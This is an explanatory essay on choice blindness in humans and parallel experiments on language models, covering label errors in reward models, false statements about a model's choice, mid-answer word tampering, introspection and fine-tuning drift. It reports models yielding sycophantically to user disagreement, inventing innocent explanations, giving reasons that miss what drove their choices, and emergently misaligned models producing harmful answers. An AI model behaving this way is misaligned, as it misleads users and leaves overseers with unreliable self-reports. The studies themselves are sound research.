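All of this assumes that people who don't object haven't noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) argues that many notice but keep quiet. In two experiments, 64 people chose between pairs of pictures on a computer. On eight of the 30 rounds, the screen then showed the rejected picture for five seconds before they had to explain their choice. The researchers measured their pupils, which widen with surprise or arousal, and afterwards asked them to identify the swapped rounds.

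Participants' pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they reported the swap. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detected swaps they did not report, and say it casts doubt on the general validity of choice blindness.

The pupil results suggest that the rejected picture affected people differently from the chosen one, but they don't show that people knew why. A person may have looked longer at the picture she preferred, which would make the rejected one less familiar, and her pupils might react to that without her realizing that it was the wrong picture. The samples were also small. In the first experiment, only 11 people had data for swaps that they neither reported at the time nor identified later.

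People's later reports of having noticed a swap are also ambiguous. In the 2005 face experiment, the share of swaps that people said they had noticed rose from 13% to as much as 26% once Johansson and colleagues had questioned them and explained the trick. Some participants had presumably noticed and stayed silent, but others may have worked it out only after the researchers told them what to look for. Someone who still remembers which picture she chose can identify the swap afterwards even if she missed it at the time, just as Marta could have recalled her 6 if the researcher had asked. Many people also believe they would notice such a trick, so they may be too ready to say they did.

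Whether people notice that their choice has been switched depends heavily on how researchers question them. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when researchers used a special interview to draw out people's experience of choosing. Evidently, people can have knowledge of their own choice that comes to mind only when prompted.

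### Politeness and trust in the experimenter

Participants may also hesitate to point out a researcher's mistake. Marchant and colleagues tested this in three experiments by making the researchers seem more or less competent. Participants chose between faces on a screen and explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth". One button was labelled "I chose the other card".

In the first experiment, with 77 students, a fake Windows error interrupted some sessions after the first of three swaps. An actor playing a researcher fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

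In the second experiment, an actor in the waiting room praised or criticized the laboratory before the session. None of the participants who heard praise reported the first swap, while 25% of those who heard criticism did. An online version with 442 people varied only the welcome message and produced a similar but weaker effect, which again faded after the first swap.

People who doubted the researchers were also slightly more likely to report swaps that hadn't happened, at least in the second and third experiments. This suggests that some of them had become more willing to blame the experiment when something felt wrong. Those who trusted the researchers could attribute the same feeling to their own mistake. In the moral survey, participants who caught a reversal said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

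However, politeness alone is a poor explanation. Clicking a button is less awkward than contradicting someone face to face, yet the students who saw no error reported only 13% of the first swaps, the same share as in 2005. Even the groups that had reason to doubt the researchers reported fewer than half. Marchant and colleagues also note that people's tendency to comply or seek approval has repeatedly failed to predict whether they report a swap. Hall and colleagues add that their participants seemed surprised and curious when they learned about the trick, which would be odd if they had known all along.

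The lasting change in political attitudes is even harder to explain as politeness. A student who was only humoring the experimenter could have returned to her real opinion on the paper form a few minutes later, or a week later when the old statements appeared among new ones. She might have wanted to stay consistent with what she had said aloud, and Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a view to someone may act as a public commitment. That could account for part of the extra shift among people who gave reasons, but people who only acknowledged the false answer also shifted their attitudes.

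### Weak preferences and unchanged ones

People may fail to object to a switch because they cared little about their original choice. This is plausible for faces, and it was partly true of opinions in the political experiments. In the first experiment, average confidence was 56 out of 100 for the altered answers people accepted and 70 for those they corrected. In the second, the figures were 58 and 77. Deeply held values should be harder to switch than opinions on who runs the schools. But an average of 56 or 58 is far from indifference, and some people missed reversals of the most extreme moral ratings.

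McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, studied a choice with larger stakes, though the money was imaginary. They asked participants to divide a pension contribution among three to six investment funds, then secretly replaced one fund before asking them to explain their selection. The 98 people in the analysis detected at most 37.2% of the replacements. They noticed more often when the new fund was much riskier or safer than the original, and those who knew more about finance also noticed more often.

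Only 20% of the explanations from people who missed the switch implied that the person's preferences had changed significantly, and 62% stuck to the original preferences. A cautious investor, for example, might have explained her choice of a risky fund as though the fund were safe, which would misdescribe the fund but not her preference. A swapped fund is only one item among several, so it is easier to overlook than a reversed opinion. Even so, the result shows that someone can fail to notice that a record of her choice is false without adopting the preference it implies.

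### Wrong about the choice, or changed by it

Philosophers who have analyzed these experiments distinguish between two explanations. In the first, which they call choice error, a person who defends the wrong option is mistaken about what she chose and what she prefers. In the second, which they call choice change, seeing the false record has changed her preference. She then describes her present preference correctly but doesn't notice that it was different a few minutes ago.

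They argue that choice change fits at least some cases, especially moral and political ones. They think we should generally believe what people say they prefer, and they point out that people's later answers often agree with the option they defended. They also distinguish choice blindness from the confabulation in the stocking experiment, where shoppers knew which pair they had picked and were wrong only about why.

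Choice blindness bears more directly on value drift if a person's opinion has actually changed without her noticing. But the follow-up answers don't settle whether it has. Someone who still mistakenly believes that she opposed national control of schools last week may rate it low again only because of that belief. To distinguish a changed opinion from a mistaken belief about one's opinion, researchers could reveal the deception, show people their original answers, and ask which view they hold now. Those whose opinion had changed might keep the new one, while those who were only mistaken should return to their original answer.

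One explanation is unlikely to cover all the experiments. The pension explanations suggest that most people who missed a switch made an error, while the political results are at least compatible with change. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

### Minutes compared with years

Choice blindness differs from gradual change in ways that make it risky to reason from one to the other. As with Marta's doctored form, the researchers altered the record of an opinion, whereas in value drift the opinion changes and the record stays the same. The experiments also relied on deception by someone participants had reason to trust, which is not a regular part of how people's values change in everyday life.

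People who miss a complete reversal within minutes may still notice a small change spread over ten years. Gradual change gives them less to notice at any one moment and more time to forget where they started, but ten years also provide evidence that a five-minute experiment does not. Friends comment, old diaries turn up, and a person who has stopped caring about her career may notice that she has turned down two promotions.

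The political experiments followed people for only a week, and the effect had shrunk by then. Strandberg and colleagues suggest giving people false feedback about their personal values to see whether they become, for example, more altruistic or patriotic. They note that researchers know little about how such a change would affect attitudes or behavior, and that some studies have linked real changes in values to major life events over much longer periods.

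## Swapped choices and altered words: the same tests on language models

A language model's record of its own choices is text in its context, which a researcher can edit or contradict. Several researchers have run versions of the choice blindness experiments on models this way. One study also applied the method to people doing the kind of work that shapes how models behave.

### People who label AI answers

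Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback for preference optimization. People pick the better of two answers, and a separate program, the reward model, learns from these picks to score answers. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score well. The method assumes that people's picks express preferences stable enough to learn from.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 online workers 20 such comparisons each. After half of them, workers saw a new page with only the answer they had picked and were asked to explain their choice. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

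Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%, close to the 87% that people missed at the time in the 2005 experiment with faces. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had preferred an answer in which Lucifer's title "morning star" came from the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

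Wu used language models, with manual checks, to trace where the reasons came from. In 21% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fit the substituted answer. In 34.5%, their reasons fit the answer they had originally chosen, and in 35.5% the reasons were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). Wu takes the 34.5% as a sign of implicit memory. But some of those people may have remembered their choice correctly and missed the swap because they typed the reason they already had in mind without reading the page.

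The swaps did not corrupt any labels, since participants had already clicked on their choice, and ordinary labeling platforms don't swap answers. The result suggests that asking people to justify their labels would rarely expose a mistaken click or a software fault. Wu's more direct evidence on whether labels are reliable is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%.

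### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. A reward model of this kind learns scores *r* such that the difference between two answers' scores matches the odds that people prefer one to the other. If *p* is the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, then

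*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. The reward model's scores for the two should then differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, the share favoring A falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the difference in scores shrinks by almost half, to about 0.75. The model still ranks A first, so a test that only counts correct rankings won't detect the change.

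Wu found this pattern in two reward models. The average difference in scores halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model's ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors on close comparisons did far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones.

Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half of the labels were wrong, the model's picks were no better than random ones, although its scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. Both results were bound to happen, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, and the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of eight even when the scores are random. Wu did not train a language model with these rewards,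 so we don't know how much its behavior would have changed.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Developers sometimes use language models in place of human labelers, so Wu tested 15 models from eight providers on 200 comparisons from the same dataset. Each model named the better answer and explained why. In the next message, Wu told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when it had chosen B) and asked it to elaborate. In a control condition, Wu used the same wording with the correct letter.

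Nine of the models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In Wu's pilot with the model DeepSeek-V3, the model accepted the false choice only once in 100 comparisons. It had rejected Response A as unhelpful and repetitive, but when Wu told it that it had preferred A, it praised the same response as focused and clear.

These figures look far better than the 91% that people missed, but the models had an advantage because their original answer and reasons were still in their context when they received Wu's false statement. A person looking at a swapped photograph has to compare it with a memory. People would be in the models' position if a researcher handed each of them a signed note recording their choice and reasons, and few would then defend the wrong face.

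A model can reread such a note without remembering the choice. A stranger or a different model could spot the contradiction between the note and the false statement just as well. A low acceptance rate therefore shows that a model reads its context carefully, but not that it has special access to its own past decisions.

Wu also ran a version in which the model first answered with only a letter and gave no reasons. In this version, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of false choices, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six models rejected nearly all false choices in both versions. Wu concludes that some models check the false statement against their earlier reasons, while others go back to the two responses they were comparing.

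The letter was still in the context, however, so DeepSeek-R1 could have read which answer it had picked. Its earlier reasons may have helped by making the contradiction harder to ignore. A paragraph criticizing Response A conflicts with a request to praise it, whereas a lone "B" might be a slip that the user has corrected. The experiment can't show whether the model failed to compare the letters or compared them and deferred to the user.

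If Wu had deleted the first answer altogether, the models would have had no record of it and could only have judged the pair again, whereas people who lose their notes may still remember something.

Wu reports that models accepted false choices more readily when their original preference was weak. However, Wu called a preference "weak" when it disagreed with the human label, and a model can be quite certain and still disagree with people.

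### Giving way to an opinion

In a third condition, Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen but said the other was much better and they should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4%. Wu excluded the other two models because a coding error had added a false statement about their choice.

The calm message misstates the model's choice without saying which response is better, so a model that accepts it has either missed the contradiction or noticed it without objecting. The pressure message states the choice correctly, so a model that changes its preference has deferred to the user (sycophancy) rather than mistaken what it chose. Models that reliably corrected the false statement still gave up the same preferences when the user disagreed. Studies of people have had trouble making this distinction between unawareness and politeness.

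A single unexplained opinion hardly justifies switching in nine cases out of ten. Some switching may have been reasonable, since the comparisons were often close, and the dataset's creators and its human labelers agreed on them only about 63% of the time.

### An earlier answer as evidence

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much a model's earlier answer affects its final one. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, a city and asked which of two latitudes was correct. In a second message, they either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". The message usually included advice from a fictitious second model, along with how often that model was supposedly right. The researchers then asked for a final answer.

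Hiding a model's first answer removes any record of it, which isn't possible with human participants because they would remember what they said. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and the message contained no advice.

The researchers repeated the experiment but told Gemma that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size. This time, showing the answer made no significant difference. Gemma gave a different answer in 33.2% of cases when the first was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

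This is nearly the opposite of good reasoning. Gemma had worked out its first answer from the same question and knowledge it still had, so seeing the answer again gave it no new information. An answer from a different model would have been better evidence, because that model would make partly different mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. In the political experiments at Lund, people also moved toward answers they believed were their own.

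In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, which resembles choice blindness. However, this figure combines trials with different kinds of advice, some of which may have supported the wrong answer.

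Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. Let *c* be a model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the accuracy of an adviser who picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the model's confidence should become

*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

This falls below one half only if *c* is smaller than *a*, so a model should switch only when the adviser is more likely than the model to be right. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, a model with a confidence of 0.8 should drop to about 0.63 and keep its answer. Gemma usually switched when its own answer was hidden, unless its confidence exceeded 0.96. Even when the adviser was supposedly right only half the time, no better than chance, the threshold was 0.77.

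Gemma thus tended to keep an answer presented as its own, but overreacted to contradiction. The models Wu tested likewise kept their recorded choice when the user misstated it and abandoned it when the user disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues found similar biases in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but all of these models are now several generations old.

### Changing words as the model writes

Researchers can also alter a model's words while it is answering. Cetoli (2026) asked 19 models 100 simple factual questions in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested each model on every question with 100 different replacement words and with the phrase "Mandela effect", the popular name for a false memory that many people share.

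Three of the 19 models also judged all the replies by majority vote. Individual models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of their replies. Far more replies derailed, becoming repetitive or incoherent or fixating on the word. The models almost never recognized that someone had replaced a word. The highest rate for any model was 1.3%, and the rate across all 19 was below 0.1%. The phrase "Mandela effect", a possible hint, mostly led to more derailed replies.

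Cetoli also measured surprise, which is high when a model continues with words to which it gave a low probability. A piece of text with probability *p* has a surprise of −ln *p* nats. Cetoli averaged this over the eight pieces of text after each replacement, leaving out the replacement itself, and compared it with the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. Surprise rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats, which means that the probabilities of the chosen words were typically about 6% to 42% lower than in the unaltered answer.

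| Model | Replies that remarked on the odd word | Replies that derailed | Rise in surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 82% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 97% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 79% | 0.06 |

The models whose predictions changed most did not comment most often. Qwen2.5-14B remarked on the out-of-place word more than three times as often as gpt-oss-20B, although its surprise rose only a third as much.

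When models did comment, they usually invented an innocent cause. One apologized for writing "Rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say. Another treated "doormat" as a typo in the user's question, and a third claimed it had been trying to be playful. These explanations fit the earlier definition of confabulation, if we set aside whether a model can be sincere. They are also reasonable guesses, since a stray word is usually a slip or a joke, and very few writers have had their words replaced as they wrote.

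Cetoli tested only models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. The smallest rises in surprise are also hard to interpret, because Cetoli compared surprise right after each replacement with the average for a whole unaltered answer. The words that follow "the" may be harder to predict than average even in an unaltered answer.

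### Registering a change without reporting it

Any program that predicts text will become less certain after reading "the capital of scarf", whoever wrote it, so a rise in surprise doesn't mean that a model has recognized tampering. To report the tampering, the model would also have to infer from the odd phrase that the words were not its own, and then mention this in an answer about something else.

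The signals behind these two responses may be separate. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as chat assistants are less uncertain about the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. Part of the effect comes from an internal measure of how unexpected the latest word was. When the researchers artificially raised that measure, the models became more uncertain about their next words.

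They then asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". When asked whether someone else had written that opening, the model correctly reported that someone had. They next replaced its internal representation of the question with one taken from a prompt specifically about haggis. The model then accepted the opening as its own.

Replacing only the part of the representation related to surprise left the verdict unchanged, while replacing everything else reversed it. The model's report apparently came from comparing the answer with the topic it was going to write about, rather than from its surprise. If other models work this way, an altered word can disturb their predictions without changing their reports about themselves. That would help explain Cetoli's results, although the experiment covered one older model and a handful of short prompts.

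In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, ran a related test on the company's Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word it brought to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. He then inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's internal processing of the original sentence, without changing any visible text. After this change, Claude Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Inserting the representation after the forced word had no such effect.

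The model must therefore have used something besides the words in the text, which looks more like remembering an intention than the note-reading in Wu's experiment. But a model's internal states depend on the text and the weights, so a second copy that reads the same conversation will arrive at the same states, including the same intention. Unlike a person's memory, this one is not private, and it is available only while the text remains in the context.

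Prompting models to look for tampering helps only a little. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four models that someone might have edited their written reasoning. The models spotted the edits only slightly more often than chance, and no better in their own reasoning than in another model's. Africa, Souly and colleagues, in *Prefill awareness*, found that models detect a doctored conversation history inconsistently, and rarely without being prompted.

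### Choices that did not exist until the model stated them

Sometimes a model has no earlier choice to remember. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models named one as though recalling it, but across repeated games their answers were spread over all ten.

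Shkolnikov argues that no game contained a secret choice. Every game had the same text up to the final question, so the model was in the same state each time and couldn't already have chosen 3 in one game and 7 in another. The difference arose only when the model answered, because programs usually pick each piece of a model's output at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns.

When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the context, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability, so they could keep track of a choice once one existed. Once a model had named an option at random, it stuck to that option about 99% of the time.

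The models' explanations followed the same pattern. When Shkolnikov asked a model why it had named an option, it gave a reason for that option, even though the choice was random. When he had already written a choice and a reason into the context, the model repeated that reason. The reason a model gives after choosing may be a rationalization even when it fits the choice perfectly.

The shared state can still contain a leaning. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models asked to think of a food tend to settle on the same few foods, and that this leaning is present before they write the first word. If Shkolnikov's models had strongly favored option 7, their answers would have agreed from game to game, and it would have been fair to say the preference existed in advance.

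The experiment is also a reason for caution in research on value drift. When Shkolnikov asked about the secret option at several points in one game, he might get 3, then 7, then 1, then 8. Other researchers had interpreted such answers as a drifting belief, but the drift almost disappeared when a choice was written into the context. Likewise, a model that gives different answers about its values on different occasions may never have had a settled value on that point.

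### The reason a model names and the one that predicts its choices

A model has no real reason for the number it picks at random, but many of its other choices follow a pattern. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared that pattern with the reasons models give. They asked models to choose between two options that differed on four attributes, with neither option better on all four, and to name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

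The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. The log odds of choosing option A are the sum of *β* × *d* over the four attributes, plus a constant for any general preference for A. Here *d* is A's advantage on an attribute, from −2 to 2, and *β* is the weight of that attribute.

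Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5, safety 1.2 and adherence 0.4. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on adherence, and the drugs are equally durable. The contributions are 3.0, −1.2 and 0.8, which add up to 2.6, so the model should choose A about 93% of the time. Efficacy contributes most, so Freedman and Toni would treat it as the driver of the choice. If the model says adherence mattered most, its stated reason doesn't match that driver.

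Across four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning, the formula predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute that the models named matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant feature, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that feature in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

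The 61.0% match rate probably understates how accurate the models' reasons were. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that best supported the option the formula predicted. If a model chose a different option and named an attribute in favor of it, that would almost always count as a mismatch. If all matches came from the 80.4% of choices that the formula predicted correctly, the match rate among those choices was 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

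Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the two strongest attributes contributed about equally. When the contributions were that close, models named a different attribute from the driver in 42.0% of cases, even when the researchers defined the driver by the option the model actually chose. The rate was 11.0% when one attribute clearly dominated.

A further test suggests that some of the mismatches were more than technicalities. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named was not the driver, the researchers removed each from the problem in turn. Removing the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the models did not always answer the same problem in the same way, but that affects both figures and doesn't explain the gap between them.

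The models in this study were therefore more like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers in some cases than in others. They often named something that did matter, though not always what mattered most. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) likewise found that models' explanations can be plausible without mentioning what had most influenced the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that reading a model's explanation helps someone predict its answers to similar questions. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can leave out the main cause and still contain useful information about how a model will behave.

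### When the record is right and the model has changed

In all of these tests, the models' weights stayed the same, as did whatever values those weights encode. The researchers changed the record of a choice, the words of an answer or the options on offer. As with Marta's doctored form, a model that misses such a change has not missed a change in its values. Wu acknowledges that the study did not examine how preferences drift over time.

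After fine-tuning, an old transcript still correctly shows what the earlier model chose, but the weights that now process it are different. To detect the change, the model would have to answer the old question again and compare the two answers. Comparing the transcript with a false statement, as Wu's models did, would not help.

Two of the findings suggest how to do this properly. The test should hide the old answer until the model has given its new one, because models tend to repeat an answer labeled as their own, which could conceal a real change. A single difference between the answers would be weak evidence of change, because when Freedman and Toni reordered a problem or asked it again, a model's choices agreed only about 73% of the time, even without fine-tuning.

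## What language models say about their own dispositions, before and after training

Training changes a model's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving in when a user objects. A model might then describe its new dispositions correctly without being able to identify them as new.

### How training moves a model's values

Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of four Llama and Qwen models at intervals during training, asked every copy the same 550 questions, and used GPT-4o to classify the stance of each answer. Most of the change in stance happened early in supervised fine-tuning. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca,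 a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15 instead.

Each model had shifted toward the stance most common in its training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in expressed values was a side effect.

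Preference optimization with two standard datasets moved the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which understates some of their results. One of the three methods they tried raised support for climate action by 0.27, a larger shift than training on Alpaca had produced on immigration. They suspected that the data limited the effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mostly in length and style. So they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With the supportive answers marked as preferred, one method raised support on immigration by 0.53, while another still left it unchanged.

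### Telling drift from chance

Kaplan compared two rounds of answers from each unchanged model to 180 questions about whether it would decline resources or influence that its task didn't require. The rounds typically differed by about three percentage points by chance, so a three-point drop after fine-tuning would be weak evidence of a change in values.

Changes in rare behavior are especially hard to detect. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 0.4% of the time before an update and 0.9% afterwards. Kaplan calculates that detecting this difference reliably would take about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

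He created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared each model with one trained only on correct answers to the same questions, because any fine-tuning can change behavior. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers about resources fell in Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers.

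| Harmful share of training answers | Fall with reasoning off (points) | Fall with reasoning on (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

The fall of 4.7 points is too small to distinguish from chance. At 75%, the same weights behaved almost normally with reasoning on and much worse with it off. This complicates any test of self-knowledge, because if that model said it turns down resources it doesn't need, the statement would be about right with reasoning on and badly wrong with it off.

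### Describing the present and reporting a change

In a hypothetical experiment, a company fine-tunes a model for customer service, and researchers measure three of its tendencies before and after. They then ask the fine-tuned model how often it shows each tendency now and how often it did before.

| Tendency | Measured before | Measured after | Model's account of now | Model's account of before |
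|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines resources it doesn't need | 90% | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Admits when it is unsure | 50% | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| Corrects a customer's mistake | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model's account of its present behavior is never off by more than two points. But it reports no change, even though its behavior has changed by an average of 20 points in absolute terms. Marta made the same mistake when she assumed that she had always been cautious.

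If the researchers had also recorded the model's description of itself before the fine-tuning, and that description had been equally accurate, they could have found most of the change by comparing the two. Accurate self-reports can therefore reveal drift to someone who keeps them, even if the model can't detect it. Most research so far has tested only whether models describe their present behavior correctly.

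### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

A model's description of itself can be accurate without distinguishing it from other models. For example, "I rarely lie, and I sometimes give in to pressure" may be true of every chatbot. Blandfort and Pawar call such descriptions generic, and they designed their September 2026 study to separate them from self-knowledge.

They tested nine models from six laboratories on nine existing tests of behavior such as bias, cheating and lying under pressure. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each test covers many situations. In the one on sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its rates and correlated the predictions with its actual rates. A model that predicted the same rate for every situation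 in a test scored 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

| Basis for predicting a model's behavior | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Its account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its account of AI assistants in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its prediction from a record of its own behavior in other situations | 0.19 |
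| An outside model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| Its prediction about itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect predictor would score below 1. The median score, as a share of the highest attainable, was 0.00 for models' unaided accounts of themselves, 0.47 for other models' predictions about themselves and 0.69 for other models' behavior.

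The comparison between 0.35 and 0.24 is not quite fair, because averaging several models' predictions cancels out some of their individual errors. In a comparison that avoids this problem, Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's predictions about itself against its own behavior and against the other models' behavior. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so the predictions were hardly more accurate for the model that made them than for the others.

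On some tests there was little self-knowledge to have. All the models found the same academic subjects hard, for instance. To estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own, Blandfort and Pawar take the correlation *r* between its behavior and the other models' average, and the highest correlation *c* that noise allows. The share specific to the model is then

1 − (*r*/*c*)².

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, this gives about 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.04 for academic ability but as high as 0.97 in tests of whether a model working as an agent followed policy. Models' unaided accounts did no better there, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.08 on the two versions.

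Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general had one clear effect, which was to lower the rates of harmful behavior they predicted by about 15 percentage points. The larger, more recent models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

### Training models to predict themselves

The four models that Blandfort and Pawar found partly describing their former selves had been fine-tuned on records of their own behavior. The training taught them to predict the behavior it covered, but it also changed that behavior. Suppose a model gives in to objections 30% of the time and learns to say so, but the training lowers the true rate to 20%. The model then reports 30% as its current rate, when that was its rate before the training. Training it to say 20% could change the rate again.

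*Looking Inward* (2024) reports more encouraging results. Researchers trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models predicted these better than other models trained on the same data did, which suggests that they had some information about themselves that the other models lacked. When the researchers changed the models' behavior, the predictions changed with it.

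The two studies measured different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can predict a single answer because it works out much of that answer while reading the question. On any one occasion, it doesn't work out how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations. Values are more like that rate than like a single answer, since they show up across many situations. The models in *Looking Inward* did keep their predictions up to date, but nobody asked them whether they had changed.

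### Models that report what training taught them

Some fine-tuned models describe dispositions that no one has told them about. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risky options or writing insecure code, without ever naming it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that these models could later state the tendency without seeing further examples. A model relying on a general idea of AI assistants would not have given that answer, because assistants don't usually write insecure code on purpose.

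Vaugrante and colleagues extended this to broader changes. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante's team trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct versions of the same material. At each stage the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. They gave these ratings by choosing a word, giving a number, marking a scale, or answering an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits.

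The models' average self-rating, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the worst, was 0.04 before fine-tuning, 0.53 after the bad examples and 0.19 after the correct ones. The researchers also measured how harmful the models' answers were, counting only the worst of ten answers to each question, and the average before fine-tuning was 0.07.

| Training material | Harmfulness after bad examples | Harmfulness after correct examples | Self-rated harmfulness after bad examples | Self-rated harmfulness after correct examples |
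|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

These self-ratings moved in the same direction as the behavior at both stages, which suggests that models do more than recite a standard description. The trivia results are less convincing than the code results, because a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself evil only because that is the wrong answer. Corrective training also undid most of the rise in the trivia model's self-rating but less than half of the rise in its harmfulness, so a developer who relied on the self-rating would have thought the repair nearly complete.

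The findings are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. A model can detect that it has become worse overall but be unable to identify the situations in which it behaves worst. Fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of bad examples also makes a model very different from ordinary assistants, whereas the models Blandfort and Pawar studied differed from one another more subtly.

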